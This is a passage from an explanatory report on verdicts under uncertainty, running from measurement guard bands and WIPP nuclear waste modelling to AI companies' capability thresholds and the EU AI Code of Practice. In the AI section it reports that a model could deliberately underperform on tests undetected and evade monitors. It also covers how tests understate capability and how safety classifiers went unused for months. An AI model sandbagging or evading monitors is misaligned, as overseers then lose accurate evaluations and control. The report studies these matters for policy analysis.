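Taking more samples also cannot reveal an error that affects every reading in the same way. OIML's guide assumes that laboratories have already corrected for each significant error of this kind that they recognize. An unrecognized one is not part of u, so the guard band does not cover it.

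Anti-doping laboratories partly solve this problem. According to ILAC, the World Anti-Doping Agency sets one maximum uncertainty for each substance that has a threshold, usually from the pooled results of many laboratories in the same quality tests. All laboratories then use a guard band of 1.645 times that figure, whatever their own uncertainty. Pooling provides far more data than any one laboratory's validation study, and the shared guard band means that an athlete's result doesn't depend on whether the testing laboratory's own estimate of u happened to be low.

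## Nuclear waste and weapon safety: averaging the uncertainty or reporting both bounds

Nobody can measure what a nuclear waste store will release over the next 10,000 years, so regulators have to rely on computer models, which need many inputs that nobody knows well. They can still reach a verdict by averaging over everything uncertain and comparing only the average with the limit, as the EPA does for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) in New Mexico. Some engineers at Sandia who study weapon safety report both probability bounds instead.

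### A limit made of two probabilities

The US Department of Energy (DOE) runs WIPP in a salt layer about 655 metres underground. The repository takes tools, clothing, sludge and other defence waste contaminated with plutonium and similar elements. EPA expects no releases if nobody drills into the repository, because the salt slowly closes around the waste. But companies drill deep wells in the region, and over 10,000 years some may go through the repository.

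The limit is in section 191.13 of title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Containment requirements* (2006). Over 10,000 years, the total release must have

- less than 1 chance in 10 of exceeding a stated quantity, and
- less than 1 chance in 1,000 of exceeding ten times that quantity.

The rule therefore has two value limits, each with its own permitted exceedance probability. The quantity depends on how much waste the store holds. If Q is the amount of a radioactive substance that escapes, L its release limit per unit of waste, and W the number of units in the store, the "normalized release" is

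the sum, over all substances, of Q / (L × W)

and the two value limits are 1 and 10. One unit of waste contains a million curies of certain long-lived elements heavier than uranium. EPA's *CARD 34 Results of Performance Assessments* (1998), a review of DOE's first application, gives 3.44 million curies for the whole store and an L of 100 curies for the most important substances. A release of 344 curies of plutonium would thus count as 1. That is a ten-thousandth of the total.

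The same section requires only a "reasonable expectation" of compliance, because proof over such a long period "is not to be had in the ordinary sense of the word".

### Three hundred curves and their average

DOE estimates the two probabilities by simulation. It keeps chance and ignorance apart until the last step:

1. A program draws one value for each of 57 poorly known properties of the store and its surroundings.
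2. With those values fixed, the program simulates 10,000 possible futures. In each one, chance determines when and where boreholes hit the store, which waste they strike, and whether they also reach a pocket of pressurized brine below.
3. The share of futures in which the release exceeds a given size is the exceedance probability for that size. Repeating the count for all sizes gives one curve.
4. The program draws 99 more sets of values and produces a curve for each. DOE runs the whole procedure three times, which makes 300 curves.

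Each curve shows the effect of chance for one possible set of values, and the distance between the curves shows the effect of not knowing which set is true.

Section 194.34, *Results of performance assessments* (2006), determines how many curves DOE needs. At releases of 1 and 10, the highest curve must lie above the 99th percentile of all possible curves with probability at least 0.95. If the curves are drawn independently, 300 are just enough, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ is 0.951.

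DOE must display the full range of curves, but EPA's test uses only their mean. The analyst draws the mean curve by averaging the exceedance probabilities of all the curves at each release size. (For their index, Dubois and Guyonnet averaged quantiles instead.) DOE must show with 95% confidence that the mean meets both limits, so EPA checks whether the upper 95% confidence limit on the mean is within the allowed probability at releases of 1 and 10.

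### The results from 1996 to 2025

DOE's *Title 40 CFR Part 191 Compliance Certification Application* (1996) shows the whole mean curve below and to the left of the limits. According to EPA, DOE also concluded that each of the 300 curves complied. EPA certified the repository, with conditions, in May 1998. Since then, DOE has had to apply for recertification every five years.

EPA last recertified the plant in May 2022, when its *Criteria for the Certification and Recertification of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (2022) accepted a 2019 application. EPA (2025) then approved two extra waste panels after a similar calculation. In both reviews, EPA also ran DOE's programs with inputs it considered more accurate. The table shows the release that each mean curve exceeds with the permitted probability, with 95% confidence limits in brackets for DOE's results. The store complies if the release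 is below the limit.

| Calculation | Release exceeded with probability 0.1 (limit 1) | Release exceeded with probability 0.001 (limit 10) |
|---|---|---|
| DOE, 2019 application | 0.069 (0.064 to 0.075) | 0.75 (0.45 to 0.96) |
| EPA's rerun of it | 0.17 | 1.77 |
| DOE, with the extra panels | 0.061 (0.056 to 0.068) | 0.54 (0.37 to 0.67) |
| EPA's rerun of it | 0.26 | 1.97 |

Every result complies by a wide margin. In DOE's calculation for the extra panels, none of the 300 curves crossed a limit either, so the three-verdict rule would also have given "comply". In these calculations, at least, WIPP has not yet had a close case where the verdict depended on averaging.

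The reruns also show that the confidence limits do not account for a mistaken choice of the distributions from which the program samples. For the extra panels, EPA's result at the first limit is about four times DOE's and far above DOE's upper confidence limit of 0.068. The confidence limits account for random sampling error in the simulation, so more computing would narrow them.

EPA changed several such choices. DOE's drilling rate was 99 deep boreholes per square kilometre per 10,000 years, partly because DOE had counted every well of unknown depth as shallow. EPA used newer data and a corrected method, and got 153. It also raised the solubility of americium in one of the brines about thirteenfold, mainly because of inconsistencies in DOE's chemical database. Both changes moved inputs to values that DOE's original confidence limits had not taken into account, rather than widening a distribution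 to reflect greater doubt.

The mean is also not always a best estimate, because DOE averages over some unknowns and makes deliberately cautious assumptions about others. After an accident in 2014 contaminated part of the store, DOE abandoned one panel before filling it. The 2019 calculation treats that panel as full of waste and assumes that nearby tunnels stay open for 10,000 years. EPA found these assumptions physically unrealistic but accepted them as compensation for what the model could not represent well. An alternative model in which the tunnels closed at once gave lower releases.

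### When the average and the range disagree

Suppose that ten models of a waste store are equally credible. Nine of them give an exceedance probability of 0.01 and the tenth gives 0.60. The mean is

(9 × 0.01 + 0.60) / 10 = 0.069

which complies with a permitted probability of 0.10. The range runs from 0.01 to 0.60, so under the three-verdict rule the case is undecided.

The mean always gives a verdict. It also reflects how many models gave each value, while the range would be the same if nine models had given 0.60 and only one 0.01. The one model that gave 0.60 still contributes 0.060 of the 0.069. If the rule permitted only 0.05, the store would fail because of that model, although the other nine results are well below the limit. A regulator who trusts the weights has little reason to want anything other than the mean, since 0.069 is then the probability of exceeding the limit.

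But the weights may have no basis. The store complies only if the tenth model's weight is below about 15%. Equal weights do not solve the problem, because they depend on how the analyst counts models. If the team behind the tenth model submits two versions of it that both give 0.60, there are eleven models, the mean rises to 0.117, and the store no longer complies, even though nothing about it has changed.

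One doubtful weight at WIPP concerned the chemical form of plutonium, which affects how easily it dissolves underground. Since the first application, DOE had assumed a 50/50 split between a more soluble and a less soluble form. EPA concluded from the scientific literature that conditions in the repository overwhelmingly favour the more soluble form, and told DOE to assume that form unless it could justify something else. In its 2025 rerun, EPA gave the more soluble form all the weight. The original split had lowered the calculated releases, although it looked neutral.

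The mean also doesn't show whether errors would occur together. Suppose a hundred stores all rely on the same ten models. If the weights are right, about seven stores should exceed the limit on average. But because the same model is right or wrong for all of them, the actual number is likely to be either about one or about sixty. A government might reasonably care about that difference, which it can see only if someone reports the range.

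### Results near a guideline at nuclear power plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also starts from means, but it considers more than the mean when a result is close. Its Regulatory Guide 1.174 covers requests to change the licence of a nuclear power plant, for example to test a pump less often. The owner calculates how much the change would raise the yearly frequency of damage to the reactor core. The guide treats an increase of less than 1 in a million a year as very small. It allows increases of up to 1 in 100,000 a year if the plant's total is below about 1 in 10,000 a year, and the NRC normally does not consider larger increases. The guidelines for large early releases of radioactivity are similar but ten times stricter.

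The owner compares mean values with these figures, but the NRC does not treat the figures as sharp boundaries. Its review becomes more intensive the closer a result gets to one of the figures. The NRC also considers safety margins, layers of protection and later monitoring alongside the calculated risk.

NUREG-1855, a companion report on uncertainty, explains what closer scrutiny involves. The mean accounts for uncertainty about numbers such as a valve's failure rate, but usually not for uncertainty about which model is right. To address model uncertainty, the analyst identifies the key assumptions, those that could change the decision, and recalculates the risk with reasonable alternatives.

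Suppose the mean increase is 8 in a million, just under the guideline of 10 in a million, but a different assumption about how pump seals fail raises it to 20. The owner can then argue that the second assumption is not credible, refine the analysis, or offer a compensating measure, such as extra inspections of the seals or a limit on how long a backup pump may be out of service. The NRC may accept the request with that measure even though nobody knows which assumption is right.

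Under this approach, reviewers would focus on the one model of the ten that gives 0.60. Its weight would matter less than whether anyone could show that the model was wrong, or change the store so that the model gave a lower figure. This seems better than basing the decision on a weight of 10% or 16%, but it requires more judgment. Reviewers may disagree about which alternatives are reasonable, and they can't examine an alternative that nobody has thought of.

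### Sandia's weapon safety calculations

Helton, Brooks and Darby (2019), in *Evidence Theory Representations for Loss of Assured Safety*, direct their objection to averaging at an earlier stage, when the analyst chooses the distributions. They cite WIPP as an example of the traditional use of probability for both chance and ignorance. Like Dubois and Guyonnet, they object to filling gaps in the evidence with a distribution. They call it "an extreme over representation" of an analyst's knowledge to assign a probability to every smaller interval when the analyst knows only that a value is equally likely to lie in either of two parts of its range.

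Systems in which an accident could have extreme consequences can be designed with "strong links" and "weak links". A strong link is a robust part that lets the system operate only when someone intends it to. A weak link is a part that fails predictably in an accident such as a fire, and permanently disables the system. The weak link should therefore fail first. If the strong link fails first, the result is "loss of assured safety", which means the design no longer guarantees that the system won't go off, although it may not.

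In one example, five analyses each give a range for the temperature at which a link fails. Each analysis is weighted by how good or relevant it is. The question is whether the link fails between 500 and 750 °C.

| Failure temperature (°C) | Weight | Lies wholly within 500 to 750 | Overlaps 500 to 750 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 to 750 | 0.1 | no | yes |
| 550 to 700 | 0.2 | yes | yes |
| 600 to 725 | 0.4 | yes | yes |
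| 650 to 850 | 0.2 | no | yes |
| 800 to 950 | 0.1 | no | no |
| Weight of the "yes" rows | | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The belief is 0.6 and the plausibility is 0.9. If the analyst spreads each weight evenly over its interval, the probability is 0.78. The example sets no permitted probability, so it leads to no verdict.

Evidence theory still requires analysts to choose weights, which can be difficult. If all five analyses had a weight of 0.2, the belief and plausibility for 500 to 750 °C would be 0.4 and 0.8 instead of 0.6 and 0.9. Helton and colleagues suggest equal weights when sources are equally credible, and warn that ranking experts is difficult and potentially risky. Reporting both bounds avoids assuming how probability is distributed within an interval, but the bounds can still be wrong if the weights are wrong.

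### From temperatures to safety margins

To find the bounds for loss of assured safety, the analyst pairs every weak-link interval with every strong-link interval and multiplies their weights. The next table shows this for a fire, with invented failure times in minutes. The margin is the time between the weak link's failure and the strong link's.

| Weak link fails after | Strong link fails after | Weight | Margin |
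|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 12 | 25 to 40 | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 13 to 32 |
| 8 to 12 | 15 to 25 | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | 3 to 17 |
| 12 to 20 | 25 to 40 | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | 5 to 28 |
| 12 to 20 | 15 to 25 | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | −5 to 13 |

A negative margin, which means loss of assured safety, is possible only in the last row and is not certain there, so its belief is 0 and its plausibility is 0.06. Spreading the weights evenly gives a probability of about 0.009. If the regulatory limit were 0.01, this single probability would comply, but the range from 0 to 0.06 would be undecided because it includes values on both sides of the limit.

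The margin gives more information than the order of failure. If the designers wanted at least five minutes between the two failures, the plausibility of falling short would be 0.30, because the second row also allows margins below five minutes. An engineer could then see that slightly delaying the strong link's earliest failure would help a lot.

Multiplying the weights assumes independence, which may be wrong here too. A fire that started next to the strong link might heat it early and the weak link late. Without assuming independence, the last row can have a weight of up to 0.2 under the Fréchet bounds, so the plausibility of loss of assured safety could be as high as 0.2.

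Helton and colleagues calculate belief and plausibility for systems with up to two weak links and several strong ones. They do this for the occurrence of loss of assured safety and for margins of time and temperature. Many of their graphs also show an ordinary probability between the two bounds. Their aim is to introduce and illustrate the method, and they stop at the bounds without formally judging whether a weapon is safe enough.

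### Margins for a supersonic airliner

Aerospace engineers have used evidence theory in a similar way. Shah et al. (2015), in *Quantification of Margins and Mixed Uncertainties Using Evidence Theory and Stochastic Expansions*, applied it to the design of a high-speed civil transport, a proposed type of supersonic airliner. They examined the margin between a design's operating condition and the limit beyond which its performance is unacceptable, both of which can be uncertain. For example, if a part carries a load of 80 to 95 units and fails at a load between 100 and 110, the margin is between 5 and 30.

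Some of the inputs vary by chance and have known distributions, while others have only intervals from several sources. To treat them together, Shah et al. divide each known distribution into weighted intervals, which adds some artificial uncertainty. If the analyst divides a distribution into ten equally probable intervals, the one that contains the limit adds 0.1 to the plausibility of exceedance and nothing to the belief, which gives a range 0.1 wide for a probability that the analyst knew exactly. Narrower intervals reduce this problem but require more computation. Five inputs with ten intervals each make 100,000 combinations, and the program has to find the smallest and largest result for each one.

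A full simulation of an aircraft is too slow for that, so Shah et al. replaced it with a simpler formula fitted to a limited number of its runs. A formula that smooths over an extreme result would make the bounds too narrow.

The airliner calculation only demonstrates the method. An aviation authority that wanted to use such bounds for certification would still have to set a limit on the probability of a negative margin and decide whether a design may fly when that limit lies between the bounds.

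## AI company thresholds: acting as if the threshold were crossed

Unlike the rules for water, steel and nuclear waste, AI companies' rules for their own models mostly have no numerical limit. A company instead sets "capability thresholds", which describe what a model must be able to do, or help a person do, before the company strengthens its protections. For example, OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology is that a model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. The threshold includes no definition of "meaningfully" and no limit on the probability of the harm.

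Tests of a model can still lead to the same three verdicts. When the verdict is undecided, the best-known policy is to apply the protections as if the model had crossed the threshold. On the Hurwicz scale from the drinking water example, this policy gives the optimistic bound a weight of 0.

### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Until early 2026 the policy was built around "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs), sets of protections that grew stricter as models became more capable. The threshold for moving from ASL-2 to ASL-3 was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

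According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the policy required the company to move up a level when its models reached the thresholds, and also "if we have not yet determined that they are sufficiently far below them". As under ISO 14253-1, the standard for machined parts, uncertainty counted against the party that had to prove its claim. Anthropic had to show that its models were below the thresholds by some margin, or else adopt stronger protections.

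That margin works like a guard band, but nobody has fixed its width. The first version of the policy did set a sixfold "scaling buffer" between the models Anthropic tested and the point of danger. In October 2024, the company reported in the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026) that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer. Its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates.

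Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in early 2025, did not need ASL-3, but expected that a later model might. Claude Opus 4 followed in May. Its *System card* (2025), Anthropic's report on the model's tests and safeguards, covers trials of how much the model helped people, probing by experts, virology tasks and knowledge questions. After these tests, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 gave the kind of help that ASL-3 is meant to guard against, so the model was undecided at that threshold. Anthropic did rule out the need for anything stronger than ASL-3, which put the model below the next threshold.

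Anthropic launched Opus 4 under ASL-3 while stating that it had "not yet determined" whether the model required it. The safeguards had two parts:

- **Misuse.** Separate AI classifiers read users' requests and the model's answers in real time and block a narrow class of weapons-related content. Anthropic added wider monitoring, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and a process for fixing them quickly.
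- **Theft.** More than 100 security controls protect the model's weights, the numbers that a thief would need in order to run it. Two people must authorize access to them. Because the files are very large, Anthropic also began to limit how fast data can leave its systems, which gives it time to notice a theft.

Anthropic kept the option of removing or adjusting these protections if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had started preparing them before it had a model that might need them. Without that preparation, acting as if the threshold were crossed would have meant delaying the launch.

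### Why tests rarely rule out a capability

Ruling out a capability takes much more evidence than establishing one. A single success can prove that a model is able to do something, but a model that fails might still succeed in another test or with different instructions or tools.

Small trials are part of the problem. Suppose that 16 people attempt a harmless stand-in task without a model and 4 succeed, while 16 others attempt it with the model and 9 succeed. The success rate is 2.25 times as high with the model, but the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9 to 5.8 for that ratio. If the company considers a threefold increase dangerous, the trial is undecided because the interval includes 3. With the same success rates, the company would need about 175 people in each group to bring the upper limit down to 3.

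More participants would not help if the test understates what the model can do. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or make several attempts. The company thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. In its more recent exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2, teams of experts reported significant operational problems that may have come from the software around the model. A later fix to that software could make the same model more useful.

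Tests can also become too easy. Once a model gets nearly everything right, its score gives no upper limit on its ability. According to a commentary on Anthropic's latest overall risk assessment, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), this had happened to the company's best task-based tests of automated AI research. Scores can also overstate a model's ability if it saw the answers during training.

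The newest difficulty is that a model may recognize a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform without detection, though this finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. The card also reports that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. Still, a low score now supports "below the threshold" only if the company can also argue that the model was trying, which repeating the tests cannot show.

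Companies fill the gaps with judgment, which outsiders may find hard to check. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research and development to a catastrophic degree. METR agreed with the conclusion, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. Later evidence persuaded it, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Anthropic's case relied partly on a staff survey, in which METR found that one missing answer had been counted as negative. METR recommended a larger sample and more finely graded answers, and noted that it is hard to get well-calibrated replies to such surveys.

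### From "treat as High" to "meets Critical" at OpenAI

OpenAI used the same default two months after Anthropic. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* reports that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but chose to treat it as High and activate the matching safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5* repeats this statement almost word for word about the company's next main model.

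On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, including training and testing.

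The undecided period lasted less than four weeks. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that some of the answers had been in the model's training data. The company built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor. Experts also watched the model find and exploit unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that the model met the Critical threshold.

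The precaution was justified, because if OpenAI had waited for proof, it would have run a model with Critical capabilities under weaker controls for those weeks. OpenAI released the model only two days after the verdict because it had built the safeguards while the case was still undecided and judged them sufficient. Under OpenAI's approach, a model that crosses the threshold needs certain protections but can still be sold.

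### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind's framework defines Critical Capability Levels for dangers such as cyberattacks, and a lower "alert threshold" that serves as a warning. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary by a service that tracks company policies.

In April 2026 Google DeepMind added "Tracked Capability Levels" to its *Frontier Safety Framework*. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's summary of the update, these levels trigger a proportionate assessment and safeguards once a risk becomes significant but before it becomes critical. One level in the framework covers stealth and situational awareness, which affect whether a model could hide what it is doing.

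This resembles the "conditional pass" that ILAC describes for laboratories, except that Google attaches consequences to it. It also makes an undecided result less of a choice between full protections and none, since a model near the critical level should already have some. But the gap between the two levels has to be wider than the error of the tests. If a new model improves by more than that gap, or the tests understate its capabilities by more than that gap, it can pass the critical level before anyone sees the alert.

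### Where the thresholds stood in late 2026

Anthropic now distinguishes two chemical and biological thresholds. CB-1 is close to the old ASL-3 threshold. CB-2 concerns models that could replace the scarce expertise needed to develop a novel weapon. In August 2026, according to a news item on Webull, Anthropic said it was acting as though its models had crossed CB-1. It has so far judged every model to be below CB-2, but with growing doubt. In its June system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment" than before, and in September it reached the same verdict for Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

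The newest models are Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 from Anthropic, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol from OpenAI, and Gemini 4 from Google. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes and discusses the determinations for the Anthropic and OpenAI models in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) and *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). The table draws on these two pieces and on the companies' policies.

| Model | Threshold | Verdict | What follows |
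|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | CB-1, help with chemical or biological weapons | treated as crossed | at least the ASL-3 protections |
| | CB-2, replacing experts on novel weapons | not crossed | the same protections stay in place |
| | Automated AI research | not crossed, but disputed | no new commitments |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Cybersecurity, Critical | crossed | safeguards during development and after release |
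| | Biology and chemistry, High | crossed | safeguards on the released model |
| | AI self-improvement, High | crossed (Sol is below) | more monitoring and alignment checks |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Cybersecurity, critical level | not reached, but above the alert threshold | safeguards stay active |

Gemini 4 is missing because Google does not appear to have published a determination for it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page features the November 2025 results for Gemini 3 Pro.

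OpenAI's wording on biology has changed. In July 2026 OpenAI was still "treating" its models as High, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), and by November it had "determined" that GPT-6.2 met the threshold. Mowshowitz reports that scores on high-level biology tests had meanwhile fallen slightly, and doubts that the models deserve a Critical rating but is not confident that they don't.

Anthropic's verdict on CB-2 rests partly on an exercise in which experts used Mythos 5.2 to work on difficult scientific problems. Thirteen of the 16 participants in one scenario, and 14 of 16 in another, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but asks what result would have led to the opposite one. The lack of an answer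 is a serious gap, because a decision rule has to be set in advance.

MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that Anthropic depends on exercises that need many people. These exercises take time to organize, while Anthropic released three generations of the model between June and November.

The verdict on AI research is the most disputed. Anthropic's threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one, which means doubling the pace. Mowshowitz cites a METR estimate that AI is speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. That range includes 2, so the case is undecided if the estimate measures the same thing as the threshold. The estimate may measure something different, because Anthropic specified in April 2026 that the threshold refers to the pace of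 progress in AI capabilities as a whole, not the productivity of its researchers.

Anthropic therefore treats doubt differently at different thresholds. It acts as if its models had crossed the CB-1 threshold, but has declared them below the CB-2 and AI research thresholds despite the doubts. The 2025 rule, which required a model to be "sufficiently far below" a threshold, would have made those two declarations harder to defend.

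### What the precaution costs

A precautionary default mostly inconveniences legitimate users. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent some questions on biology, cybersecurity and other risky topics to an older, less capable model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that these safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests and that they trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. Suppose they trigger in 4% of sessions, and one session in a thousand is a real attempt at misuse. Even if the safeguards catch every such attempt, 39 of every 40 interventions affect harmless users.

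Companies can reduce this burden by checking who is asking. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer restrictions, and organizations doing useful work in biomedicine or cybersecurity can apply for it. OpenAI gave Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers first. It warned other users that its monitors might slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

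These drawbacks seem tolerable compared with the possible harm, at least for filters on a narrow range of topics. They would be much greater if the rule required a company to stop training or withhold a model altogether.

Acting as if the threshold were crossed also makes the verdict less informative. OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models, from the flagship to the cheapest, as High in both biology and cybersecurity. A reader can't tell from that label which models the company has seen do something dangerous and which it has merely failed to clear. EPA's "intermediate" class on the Housatonic had the same defect. The August announcement about Astra was more informative. Outsiders could tell from the words "cannot rule out" that the case was open, and they could see when that changed.

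Anthropic's risk ratings show a similar effect. In August 2026 it raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It thought its arguments would probably still support "very low", but chose the higher rating because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Anyone who sees only the two ratings would assume that the estimated danger had grown.

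The default also protects nobody if the safeguards aren't running. In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that its biological classifiers had been missing from contractors' conversations for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* considers this the most serious item in the risk report. Anthropic had the right rule on paper throughout, but had not noticed that the classifiers were missing.

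### Thresholds that moved as models approached them

A company can change a rule it wrote itself. Anthropic narrowed the security standard about a week before it activated ASL-3. The old version did not require protection against "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and the new one extended this exemption to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision. A forum post titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* appeared on the day of the Opus 4 launch.

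From March 2025 Anthropic's policy had two thresholds for AI research. A model crossed the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company then had to set out the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but conceded that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, partly acting as if the threshold had been crossed.

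Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed AI R&D-4 and kept only the higher threshold, the doubling of progress. It also dropped the implied promise to pause if Anthropic could not keep risks acceptable. In its place, Anthropic now publishes a list of non-binding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on overall risk.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund summarize Anthropic's reasons. If Anthropic alone slowed down, less careful companies could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The old rule also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed the threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive measures or a pause.

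The second reason is also an argument against relying on the precautionary default when the stakes are highest. Acting as if a threshold were crossed when the test results are uncertain is easy to accept if it means adding filters. But if it could mean stopping development, the people who judge the tests have a strong reason to conclude that the results are not uncertain.

Williams and Freund worry that without the promise to pause, Anthropic is more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse. But they had already thought a pause unlikely, and the old policy let Anthropic lower its protections if competitors did not match them. They conclude that it is better to be honest about such limits than to make a commitment the company would not keep. Existing protections, including ASL-3, stayed in place. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible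 Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic can change the policy's contents at any time, so everything depends on trusting the company.

In May 2026 Anthropic revised the threshold for novel weapons, two weeks before it launched the model for which that verdict became "much less clear". It said the new wording would better track the threat it was concerned about. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, complains that the new version covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise and leaves out other ways it might help. The timing doesn't prove a motive, since a company also learns what is wrong with a threshold by trying to apply it. But an outsider can't easily tell whether a revision corrects the threshold or weakens it when the same company writes the threshold, runs the tests and decides on the result.

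Some revisions have made the rules stricter. Google's April 2026 update raised the security standard for models that people could misuse, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. Anthropic's version 3.2, also from April, lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewer.

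## AI laws and the EU code of practice: who must show that a risk is acceptable

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind write their own risk thresholds and can rewrite them. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on the most advanced models, but these laws still let the companies set the thresholds. Only the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice adds a rule for doubtful cases, which requires the company to show that the risk is acceptable.

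Independent experts drafted the Code for the European Commission, which published it in July 2025. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial website by one of the drafters, reproduces the final text. The Safety and Security chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", which the EU's AI Act presumes for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The drafters assumed that the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

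### How a company decides that a risk is acceptable

A company that has signed the Code goes through these steps before it puts a model on the market:

1. It identifies the risks. Some are compulsory, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, large-scale cyberattacks, and loss of human control over the model.
2. It tests the model and estimates how probable and how severe each harm is. The estimate can be a word such as "moderate", or a range of probabilities paired with a range of damage in euros.
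3. It compares the model with "risk tiers", which it has defined itself in terms of what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and there must be at least one that the model has not reached.
4. It applies a safety margin and decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.
5. It goes ahead only if the answer is yes.

The margin must be "appropriate" and allow for three kinds of error. The model may become more capable after the tests. The tests may have understated its abilities, and to allow for this the company can look at how accurate similar past assessments were. The safeguards may also fail, for example because users get around them.

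If the company has not determined that the risks are acceptable, or can foresee that they soon won't be, it must add safeguards and assess the model again before going further. Where necessary, it must also restrict the model, keep it off the market or recall it.

A company can change its tiers, but it has to record how and why in a changelog. It must also give the Commission's AI Office the unredacted new version within five business days.

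### Undecided counts as not acceptable

Under the Code, a company either has or has not "determined" that the risks are acceptable. A company that cannot tell whether they are has not determined it, so an undecided verdict has the same effect as a violation. ISO 14253-1 treats a supplier's claim in the same way.

The tiers measure capability, but the final decision depends on the risk that remains after safeguards. The Code therefore still allows a company to add safeguards and launch a model it cannot clear, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, if it can show that the remaining risk is acceptable, even allowing for doubts about the safeguards. Otherwise, it must not proceed.

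The Code's weak point is that the company itself decides whether a risk is acceptable. It defines the risk tiers, chooses the safety margin and judges the result. The Code sets no maximum probability of harm, so a company could declare a "moderate" risk acceptable if it can justify doing so.

The company puts the justification in a Model Report, along with details of the margin, the conditions under which the reasoning would no longer hold, and any part outside evaluators played in the decision. It normally sends the report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, and does not have to wait for approval. A serious incident is one of the reasons the company must later update the report, so it can reopen the question of whether the risk is acceptable.

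### A guard band without a width

Like a laboratory's guard band, the safety margin makes a company stop short of the limit. But the laboratory in the nickel example had a known uncertainty and a required confidence level. The Code provides no confidence level, and nobody has measured the uncertainty of most AI tests.

A company could try to estimate it from past mistakes. Suppose it sets a tier at 50 solved tasks in a test of 100, and its new model solves 30. Four earlier models eventually solved 5, 8, 10 and 12 more tasks than in their first tests, once engineers had found better ways to use them. If the next gap comes from the same bell curve, a margin that covers it with 95% confidence is

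mean gap + t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

where n is the number of past gaps, s is their standard deviation and t comes from a statistical table. The result is about 17 tasks, so the company can accept scores up to 33, and the new model passes.

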